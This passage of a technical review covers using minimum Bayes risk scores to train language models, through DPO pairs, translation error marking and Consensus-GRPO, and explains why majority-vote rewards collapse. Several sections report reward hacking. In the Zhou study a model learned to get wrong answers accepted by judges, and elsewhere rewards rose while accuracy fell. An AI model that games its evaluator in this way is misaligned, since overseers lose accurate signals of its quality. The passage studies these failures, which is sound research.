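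The human study supports this training more firmly than it supported MBR decoding. On 60 AlpacaEval prompts, four volunteers compared the 13B model's answers from before and after training. They preferred the model trained on MBR pairs 28 times and the starting model six times, with 26 ties. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 5,000 trials. The model trained on best-of-N pairs beat the starting model 20 to 7, with 33 ties. Wu and colleagues take these results as evidence that the models were not merely exploiting the judge, though the volunteers may also have favoured longer answers.

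### Other pairs and other judges

BMW pairs brought no clear benefit over BW pairs. After three rounds, the 7B model scored 8.88 on AlpacaEval and 5.97 on MT-Bench when trained on BMW pairs, and 8.86 and 6.14 when trained on BW pairs. This agrees with Cui and colleagues' translation results but not with Khnaisser's.

The choice of utility mattered much more. With ROUGE-1 in place of Prometheus, training produced almost no lasting gain. The published table of these results seems to have two columns out of order, since its headings would give the 7B model an implausible 9.01 on MT-Bench. If the columns are read in the likely order, AlpacaEval scores peaked in the second round at 5.83 (7B) and 9.01 (13B), then fell to 5.42 and 8.31, close to where they began. Yet at test time, ROUGE-1 had brought more than a third of the improvement that Prometheus did. DPO can learn only from the ranking, so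 this difference fits the suspicion that most of ROUGE-1's test-time gain came from sampling and not from the ranking.

Wu and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with two judges. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 to 7.55 with Prometheus and to 7.52 with Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model. They see this as a sign that a model could improve itself through MBR decoding. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had already received Meta's full instruction training, so some of what the student learned may have come from that training.

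### Marking errors in a translation

Lyu and colleagues applied the method to error marking, a task with a very different kind of output. Their models read a source sentence and its translation, then mark each span of text that contains an error and label it major or minor. These marks show a translator where to look, which a single quality score cannot do.

The most probable annotation can be wrong here too. In one example, the German translation of "I've wanted to fly since I was a child" used "da" (because) where it needed "seit" (since). Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, assigned about 2,900 times as much probability to an incorrect annotation as to the human annotator's.

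Lyu and colleagues therefore sampled up to 256 annotations per translation and used MBR decoding to choose among them. They tested four open language models on professional annotations from the 2024 translation competition, covering English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. The candidates and pseudo-references here are sets of error marks, so the utility has to measure how well two sets agree.

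### Why F1 fails on a clean translation

The standard measure for this task is an F1 score on characters. Let S(y) be the number of characters that annotation y marks, and let C be the credit for characters that both annotations mark, with half credit where the severity differs. Then

F1(y, r) = 2C / (S(y) + S(r))

and two empty annotations score 1. If r is empty and y is not, C is zero, so the score is zero however little y marks. One doubtful comma and a whole sentence marked as wrong look equally bad. Good translation systems make this case common, because many translations contain no errors. In MBR decoding, every empty pseudo-reference then adds nothing to the score of any non-empty candidate, and so does not help to rank those candidates. BW pairs suffer as well, since a nearly correct annotation can tie with a terrible one for last place.

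Lyu and colleagues' replacement, SoftF1, gives each character a severity v of 1 inside a major error, 0.5 inside a minor one and 0 elsewhere. Let L be the length of the translation, V(y) the sum of the severities in y, and D the total difference between the two annotations:

D = Σᵢ |vᵢ(y) − vᵢ(r)|

SoftP = 1 − D / (L + V(y))

SoftR = 1 − D / (L + V(r))

SoftF1 = 2 × SoftP × SoftR / (SoftP + SoftR)

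If a translation has 100 characters and the reference marks no errors, a candidate that marks five characters as a minor error has D = 2.5 and scores 0.98. A candidate that marks 60 characters as a major error has D = 60 and scores 0.49. F1 gives both candidates a score of zero.

Lyu and colleagues tested F1 and SoftF1 on real data by adding up to six false errors, one at a time, to human annotations. When the original annotation contained no errors, SoftF1 fell after every addition, but F1 fell after only 17.3% of them, because the first addition takes it from 1 to 0 and it can't fall further. When the original annotation contained errors, both measures fell after every addition or deletion.

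SoftF1 has its own weakness, because its formulas can score an empty candidate above one that marks a real error imprecisely. Suppose the reference marks ten characters as a major error. A candidate that marks ten characters, four of them correctly, scores 0.89, while an empty candidate scores 0.90. Scores also bunch near 1 because most characters in most translations are correct, so differences of a hundredth or two are larger than they look.

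### Selecting annotations by MBR decoding

With 256 samples, MBR decoding with SoftF1 gave the highest SoftF1 score for all four models, ahead of both the most probable sampled annotation and the most frequent one. For Llama 3.3, MBR decoding scored 0.932, compared with 0.919 for the most probable annotation and 0.922 for the most frequent. Using 1,024 samples raised the MBR score only to 0.934.

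Lyu and colleagues warn that SoftF1 favours their method, since they used it both to select the annotations and to score them. On plain F1, MBR decoding scored lower than the most probable sample for Llama 3.3 (0.513 against 0.531), but higher for the other three models. Error counts are a check that doesn't depend on either formula. Human annotators marked about 9,000 major and 15,500 minor errors in the test data. Llama 3.3's most probable samples marked 18,900 major and 18,700 minor errors, and the MBR selections marked 13,100 and 20,100. The MBR selections were therefore closer to the human counts in total and for major errors, but further away for minor errors.

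A simpler utility converts each annotation to the usual penalty points, up to a maximum of 25, and compares only the totals, ignoring where the errors are. Selection with this utility improved the ranking of individual translations, but Llama 3.3's F1 score fell to 0.328 and the number of minor errors rose to 59,600.

The samples contained much better annotations than any of these utilities selected. When Lyu and colleagues used the human annotation itself to choose among Llama 3.3's 256 samples, SoftF1 reached 0.981. They consider this upper bound too optimistic, because it rewards agreement with one annotator on a task where annotators often disagree.

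### Training the error marker

To avoid sampling 256 annotations for every translation, Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 with DPO on ranked annotations. They took translations from the 2020 to 2022 competitions, ranked 256 annotations of each with SoftF1, and paired the best with the worst. The dataset had 110,699 examples, a tenth of which they kept for validation. At 256 samples per example, they generated about 28 million annotations. SoftF1 is simple arithmetic, so comparing annotations took far less compute than it would have with a judge.

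The table compares the trained model with the original on the 2024 test data. The first two measures show how closely rankings by total penalty match human ratings, both for translation systems and for individual translations.

| Method | Ranking systems | Ranking translations | SoftF1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search before training | 0.820 | 0.567 | 0.922 | 0.475 |
| Most probable of 256 samples | 0.823 | 0.568 | 0.919 | 0.531 |
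| MBR decoding with 256 samples | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.932 | 0.513 |
| Greedy search after training | 0.857 | 0.572 | 0.938 | 0.538 |

One greedy annotation from the trained model scored at least as well as MBR decoding with 256 samples on every measure. The SoftF1 scores are even more subject to the bias noted earlier, because training also optimized for SoftF1. The other measures are better evidence. Compared with greedy search before training, F1 rose by 0.063 and the ranking of systems improved by 0.037, although the ranking of individual translations barely changed. Lyu and colleagues propose combining several utilities to reduce the bias, as Kovacs and colleagues did for translation.

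Error marking suits the method in one respect because, unlike good chatbot answers, good annotations of the same translation should resemble each other. Agreement between samples is therefore a reasonable sign of quality, as it is in translation.

### Summaries, answers and questions

The three tasks in Khnaisser's dissertation fall between these extremes. The preference data came from 4,000 articles to summarize, 1,832 questions to answer and 4,000 paragraphs to write questions about. Khnaisser compared the best trained models against beam search, which makes the gains look larger on some measures than a comparison with greedy search would. The table gives BERTScore and METEOR, in that order. The last column gives the scores for the best of 32 samples, selected by BERTScore against the human answer.

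| Task | Greedy search | MBR decoding, 8 samples | Beam search after DPO on BMW pairs | Best of 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 85.6 / 26.6 | 86.0 / 26.0 | 86.2 / 26.6 | 87.4 / 31.0 |
| Answering questions | 86.0 / 25.0 | 86.9 / 24.9 | 87.4 / 28.5 | 88.6 / 30.0 |
| Writing questions | 87.5 / 39.0 | 89.3 / 40.1 | 91.1 / 42.8 | 91.5 / 48.0 |

For summaries, training improved on greedy search only in BERTScore, the utility that had ranked the training data. METEOR was unchanged, and ROUGE-L fell from 16.0 to 15.6. The other two tasks improved on both measures. In question writing, the trained model came within 0.4 points of the best sample on BERTScore but stayed 5.2 points below it on METEOR, which suggests that it learned some features that raise BERTScore but not METEOR.

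MBR decoding avoids unusual outputs, and Khnaisser checked whether the trained models had also become more consistent. The standard deviation of their scores across the test set fell from 2.40 to 2.00 for writing questions and from 2.00 to 1.72 for answers. It rose from 1.40 to 1.45 for summaries, where MBR decoding had also increased it.

The safe range of β depended on the task. With BW pairs, β = 0.01 worked for question answering but led to unusable summaries, and question generation needed a β of at least 0.5.

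### When the judge's errors return in later rounds

In a single round, selection can only favour flaws that the original model already produces. In later rounds, the samples come from a model that training has moved towards whatever the judge overrates, and MBR decoding also uses these samples as pseudo-references.

An invented example shows how a flaw can spread once enough samples share it. Suppose the utility is 0.8 when two answers are both sound or both flawed and 0.5 when only one is flawed, and the judge mistakenly adds 0.1 whenever the candidate is flawed. If 30% of the samples are flawed, a sound answer averages 0.71 and a flawed one 0.69, so the sound answer wins. At 40%, the averages are 0.68 and 0.72, so the flawed answer wins and the next set of preference pairs will train the model to produce the flaw.

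Wu and colleagues' three rounds with Prometheus showed no such collapse, and the human study supports the final model. However, they used new prompts in each round. When Finkelstein and colleagues repeated fine-tuning on selections for the same sentences, the second round made translations worse.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a clear case of a judge's errors growing under training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems, graded its own answers without a reference, and trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou made it answer without working through the problem, to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. In runs of five rounds, acceptance levelled off at about 90% and accuracy did not change significantly.

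The judge was the cause, not DPO. When Zhou instead built the pairs from exact matches with the right answer, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate did not diverge from accuracy. The share of wrong answers accepted by other judges also rose after training, from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Even a rule that required three judges from different families to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training.

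The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has less to gain from getting wrong answers accepted. When the models could reason step by step and were right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap after training was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. A pseudo-reference is similar to the judge's own answer, since the model writes it without seeing the candidate. But Zhou's remedy worked because the judge could solve about 93% of the problems where the candidate was wrong. Pseudo-references from a model that is right 20% of the time would be much less reliable, although if their wrong answers differed, they would not all support the same wrong candidate. Zhou did not test MBR decoding, so we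 don't know how far pseudo-references would have prevented the inflation.

Stylistic errors can grow in the same way. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs with an agreed verdict, and models trained on its choices with DPO wrote answers that were too short. Balancing the lengths across the whole dataset did not help, because DPO learns from each pair separately. A length limit fixed in advance caught the problem before any human evaluation. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss with a weight of 0.1 restored acceptable lengths, but a weight of 0.3 removed the intended style. Answers drifted longer with Prometheus, so the direction depends on the judge.

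The model each round starts from also matters. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. In the DPO runs, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. The trait often grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous model, but this amplification mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original. Supervised training, which also restarted each time, usually left the trait unchanged or weakened it.

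In each new round, Wu and colleagues continued training from the latest model, as Roe and colleagues did when they saw traits grow. One could instead sample new pairs from the latest model but train the starting model on them. That might limit the build-up of a judge's errors, but it could also lose some of the gains from the later rounds. Khnaisser left repeated rounds to future work, and Lyu and colleagues trained only once, so neither study shows which arrangement is better for MBR pairs.

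## Agreement among samples as a reward in reinforcement learning

DPO learns from pairs that a developer must choose in advance, and most of the ranked samples appear in none of them. Reinforcement learning can learn from every sample because it needs only a score for each, which can be the MBR score. The model also draws new samples at every training step, so the reward measures agreement among the outputs of the model it is changing, which is the method's main risk.

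### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models. Each step works as follows:

1. Sample a group of N outputs for a prompt x from the current model.
2. Score each output to get its reward Rᵢ.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R).
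4. Make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size.

In simplified form, the last step maximises

(1/N) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) × ( p_θ(yᵢ | x) / p_old(yᵢ | x) ) × Aᵢ − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in output i and p_old is the model that drew the samples. The KL term penalises movement away from a reference model, as in the derivation of DPO. Standard implementations also clip the probability ratio, so that pushing it far from 1 earns nothing extra.

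Older algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO estimates this from the group's scores instead, and *Think Natively* (2025) notes that this saves much of the resources needed for training. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the divisions by output length and by the standard deviation of the scores.

### The MBR score as the reward

In February 2026, Ichihara and colleagues proposed Consensus-GRPO, which uses each sample's MBR score within its group as the reward. The method needs a utility function but no human references, preference pairs or reward model. In the earlier example of five samples (A, A, B, C and D), the mean score is 0.568 and the standard deviation is 0.041.

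| Sample | MBR score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (each copy) | 0.52 | −0.048 | −1.17 |
| B | 0.62 | +0.052 | +1.26 |
| C | 0.60 | +0.032 | +0.78 |
| D | 0.58 | +0.012 | +0.29 |

Every sample contributes. Fine-tuning on B alone pushed C and D down, and DPO with the best and worst samples left them unchanged. With agreement as the reward, C and D also rise, C more than D.

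Dividing by the standard deviation means that the advantages would be the same if the five scores were ten times closer together, even though such small differences could be mostly noise in the metric. Ichihara and colleagues therefore also tested the Dr. GRPO version, in which near-ties have little influence.

An unlucky group of samples trains the model in the wrong direction. If the samples are A, A, A, B and C, each A gets an advantage of +0.82, while B and C each get −1.22. In this example, A comes out ahead in about 16% of groups of five and 3% of groups of 32.

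### Translation results

Ichihara and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to translate from English into Japanese, Chinese and German. They used groups of 32 samples, with BLEURT as the utility and no KL penalty (β = 0). The table gives COMET scores on the 2024 competition data, averaged over the three languages. Every trained model produced a single translation per input.

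| Method | Llama | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Fine-tuning on MBR outputs | 0.766 | 0.577 | 0.672 |
| MBR decoding, 32 samples | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.711 |
| GRPO with the model's own grades | 0.706 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| Consensus-GRPO | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.719 |
| Consensus-GRPO, Dr. GRPO version | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.748 |
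| GRPO with human references | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.787 |

On average, both versions of Consensus-GRPO beat MBR decoding, but the results differed greatly between the models. On Llama, the standard version scored below MBR decoding, and the Dr. GRPO version scored only 0.003 above it. Fine-tuning on MBR outputs did better there than both versions. Its overall average was low because on Mistral it scored below the base model. The evidence for choosing reinforcement learning over this simpler method therefore comes from the Mistral results.

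The last row shows results for the same algorithm when the reward is the BLEURT score against a human translation. The score was 0.039 higher than for the better version of Consensus-GRPO. This difference roughly measures how much is lost by using agreement among samples instead of a human reference.

Random rewards served as a control, because earlier work had found that GRPO can improve a model even when the reward carries no information. Training with random rewards raised the average score by 0.022, almost entirely through better scores for Chinese. Consensus-GRPO raised it by 0.103, so most of its improvement must come from its reward.

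In the self-judging control, the base model graded each translation from 0 to 1. Training on these grades nearly matched Consensus-GRPO, but only with a well-chosen grading prompt. With a different prompt, the average score fell to about 0.46, far below the untrained models. Consensus-GRPO avoids this problem because BLEURT has no prompt.

The method also worked with smaller groups. For Japanese, the trained Llama model beat MBR decoding at every group size from 4 to 32. The trained Mistral model did worse than MBR decoding with groups of four and better with groups of eight or more.

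### Summaries, social bias and small models

For summarization, the models trained on 5,000 news articles from XSum with groups of 16. Ichihara and colleagues also used JBBQ, a set of Japanese questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes about disability, gender identity, appearance or sexual orientation. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for the summaries, averaged over three training runs, and the percentage of JBBQ questions answered correctly. BLEURT was the utility for both tasks.

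| Method | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral | JBBQ, Llama | JBBQ, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.362 | 0.231 | 42.6% | 26.8% |
| GRPO with random rewards | 0.329 | 0.226 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on MBR outputs | 0.353 | 0.235 | – | – |
| MBR decoding | 0.365 | 0.247 | 48.0% | 31.0% |
| GRPO with the model's own grades | 0.254 | 0.222 | 46.0% | 27.4% |
| Consensus-GRPO | 0.410 | 0.247 | 49.0% | 34.4% |
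| Consensus-GRPO, Dr. GRPO version | 0.416 | 0.232 | – | – |

Training improved Llama's summaries far more than MBR decoding did, while both methods improved Mistral's by the same small amount. Training with random rewards made both models' summaries worse, so the gain on Llama is not a side effect of GRPO itself.

On JBBQ, Consensus-GRPO was clearly more accurate than both base models, but its one-point lead over MBR decoding on Llama is a difference of five questions out of 500. The correct answer is often "unknown", because the question gives no grounds for choosing a person. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the models became better at weighing evidence or answered "unknown" more often.

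Ichihara and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with other Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Most improved, but the two smallest Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, got worse. A likely reason is that a weak model's samples are poor pseudo-references. Finkelstein and colleagues suspected the same problem when they trained a small translation model on its own MBR selections.

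### When training pays for itself

On one A100 graphics processor, Consensus-GRPO took about 5 hours to train and evaluate on summarization, while MBR decoding took about 2 hours per 500 articles. Ichihara and colleagues estimate from this that training saves time after roughly 1,300 inputs.

The estimate depends on how fast MBR decoding runs. Their implementation took 14.4 seconds per article. Training took at most 3.6 seconds per article, even though it also sampled 16 summaries, compared them and updated the model. If MBR decoding ran at that speed, the break-even point would be about 5,000 inputs. Either break-even point is small for a public service but large for a one-off job.

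### What the theorem guarantees

Ichihara and colleagues prove that the expected update points in the direction that raises the average MBR score of the model's outputs. They also prove that over T steps, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Training therefore approaches a point where small changes bring no further gain, though not necessarily the best such point. The proof relies on several simplifications:

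- The reward is the exact expected utility, not an estimate from a group.
- Each text is a single action, and all texts have the same length.
- The group's standard deviation is independent of the update's direction. The Dr. GRPO version does not need this assumption.
- The objective is smooth, and the updates have limited variance.

The last step of the proof also requires the distribution that supplies the pseudo-references to stay fixed. In training it changes, because each group comes from the latest model. With a symmetric utility, the direction is still right, but the quantity that rises is then the average utility between two samples from the same model:

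Σ_y Σᵣ p_θ(y | x) p_θ(r | x) u(y, r)

In the four-output example, agreement starts at 0.60. It reaches its maximum of 1 if the model always produces the same output, whether that is A, B or any other, and whether it is right or wrong. The theorem therefore supports the claim that training increases agreement. Whether quality also increases depends on where the model starts and how long training continues.

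### Signs of narrowing

A mistake in most of the samples can spread to all of them, as in repeated rounds of DPO, but here the pseudo-references change at every training step. With β set to zero, no penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

Ichihara and colleagues sampled Llama's Japanese translations of 32 English sentences at successive points in training and scored them against human translations with BLEURT and COMET. The average score rose while the spread fell, mostly in the first 4,000 of 8,176 steps. The spread fell less in summarization.

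These results show that the narrowing did not lower average quality during the experiment. They are weaker evidence about variety, because they measure the spread of scores, not of wording. Ten different translations of equal quality would have the same spread as ten copies of one translation. A second, more direct test found that samples from later versions were increasingly similar to the best translations from earlier versions, so the outputs were converging on particular texts. This convergence helped on average because the starting points were good enough, but the data don't show what happened to sentences that most samples mistranslated.

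### Collapse when the reward counts matching answers

There is much more evidence about test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. It gives a reward of 1 to samples with the most frequent final answer in their group and 0 to the rest. This turns majority voting, the exact-match case of MBR decoding, into a training signal. If a group contains only two different answers, one more frequent than the other, GRPO's normalization makes this reward equivalent to the MBR score under exact match. With three or more different answers, the MBR score also gives partial rewards to minority answers.

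He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed where this reward leads. If the majority answer has probability p, one fully optimised update with a KL penalty of weight β changes it to

p′ = p e^(1/β) / ( p e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

With β = 1, three updates raise the majority answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93, whether or not the answer is right. Actual training steps are smaller but change the probability in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1.

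In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training with the majority vote as the reward at first matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning the settings only delayed the decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Small datasets were safer because the changes to the model stayed local.

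*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case with the same model. With majority voting as the reward, the model came to answer almost every mathematics problem with "1". Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is "1". To prevent this, the study excluded the final answer's tokens from the update, so that the reward could not directly reinforce one answer.

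Larger groups cannot correct a wrong majority, but they do make the result depend less on chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show this for questions with two possible answers. The chance that the majority among m samples differs from the model's more probable answer is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

where ρ is the probability of a correct sample. If ρ is 0.7, this bound is 28% for 16 samples and 0.6% for 64.

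Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied multiple-choice questions on which two answers start out almost equally probable. Noise in the first few groups usually determined which answer won. In the runs continued for 300 steps, an answer reached 95% probability on 1,792 questions, and the model did not later switch to another answer on any of them.

GRPO's normalization makes weak majorities more influential. With rewards of 0 and 1, each sample with the majority answer gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), where f is that answer's share of the group. The advantage is 2 when the share is 20% but only 0.5 when it is 80%. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore gives a positive reward only when one answer is clearly dominant. This avoids rewarding an answer when votes are scattered, but it still rewards a wrong answer that dominates. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and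 colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to check answers as well as produce them, and uses its checks to filter out wrong majorities. This beat training without correct answers by 4.7 to 5.9% on mathematics benchmarks.

### Do the errors cancel out?

These results don't explain why majority voting often works well before it collapses. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of prompts. All prompts share the same parameters, and a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. A wrong majority therefore matters little unless errors on many prompts push the model in the same direction.

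They compared the average update from each kind of reward with the update from correct answers, where a cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction. For majority voting, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models. Randomly reversing 20% of the correct rewards also left it at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29, because those errors all favoured the same kind of response.

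After 20 steps, training on majority votes had raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers had raised it to 84.5%. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors also accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

Another reward that Wilson and colleagues tested is closer to Consensus-GRPO. It picks a sample at random and rewards every sample with the same answer. A sample's average reward is therefore the fraction of the group that shares its answer, which is its MBR score under exact match. The cosine for this reward was 0.96, measurably below 1, because it favours frequent answers on every prompt. The cosine for a learned reward model was 0.98. The errors of a metric such as BLEURT are also likely to recur across prompts, so Consensus-GRPO may benefit less from cancellation than majority voting does, but Wilson and colleagues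 did not test a text metric.

### Other rewards based on agreement or confidence

*Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Son, Hong et al., 2026) averages a utility, as Consensus-GRPO does, but gives the resulting reward only to samples whose answers pass an external check for correctness. The reward, RoAR, uses embeddings and shared words to measure how similar the reasoning in one sample is to the reasoning in the others. It is added to the usual reward for a correct answer.

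With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RoAR raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.5% to 55.5%. Giving the agreement reward to all samples, right or wrong, resulted in 51.9%. Over three training runs the gain was smaller, from 51.6% to 53.4%, with a standard deviation of about two points for each method. RoAR improved the reasoning more clearly than the accuracy. Annotators who didn't know which model wrote each answer found unresolved errors or inadequate support in the reasoning behind 18% of correct answers with RoAR and 32% without it.

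RoAR did not make the final answers more uniform than ordinary GRPO did. At least three of four samples agreed on 48.8% of problems, compared with 48.7% for GRPO. This is good evidence that rewarding average similarity need not cause collapse, although the check against correct answers removes the main cause of collapse. Son and colleagues warn that several samples can still share the same flawed reasoning.

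In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that training on programming tasks with intrinsic rewards led to a collapse. Average response length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps, compared with about 5,300 for a model rewarded for passing tests. This is little evidence about Consensus-GRPO, because all four of their rewards measured the model's confidence in a single response. They did not test agreement between responses because two programs can do the same thing and look very different.

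*CPC-GRPO* (Kim and Kang, 2026) rewards a response if the model also assigns it high probability when the prompt is reworded. This favours answers that don't depend on one phrasing, and it improved instruction following in two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The reward still comes from the model's own probabilities, so an error that stays probable when the prompt is reworded can earn a high reward.

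He and colleagues also list EMPO, which groups samples by meaning and rewards each sample with the fraction of samples that fall in its group. This reward is an MBR score with a utility of 1 when two samples have the same meaning and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Reward for one sample | Kind of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus-GRPO | Average BLEURT score against the group | Average utility |
| RoAR | Average similarity of reasoning, if the answer is correct | Average utility with an external check |
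| EMPO | Share of samples with the same meaning | Average of an all-or-nothing utility |
| Majority voting | 1 if the answer is the most frequent one | Count of matching answers |
| CPC-GRPO | Model's probability for the response under reworded prompts | Neither |
| Confidence rewards for code | Model's certainty about its own tokens | Neither |

The documented collapses occurred in methods that count answers or reward confidence. Averaging a utility gives partial credit, which may slow such a collapse because different wordings of one translation earn similar rewards, which weakens the pressure to settle on a single text. But Consensus-GRPO was also trained for less time, with two passes through the data for translation and one for summarization, while the most stable majority-voting run collapsed after about four. A longer run that tracked both the variety of the outputs and their scores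 against human references would show whether averaging a utility prevents the collapse or only delays it.
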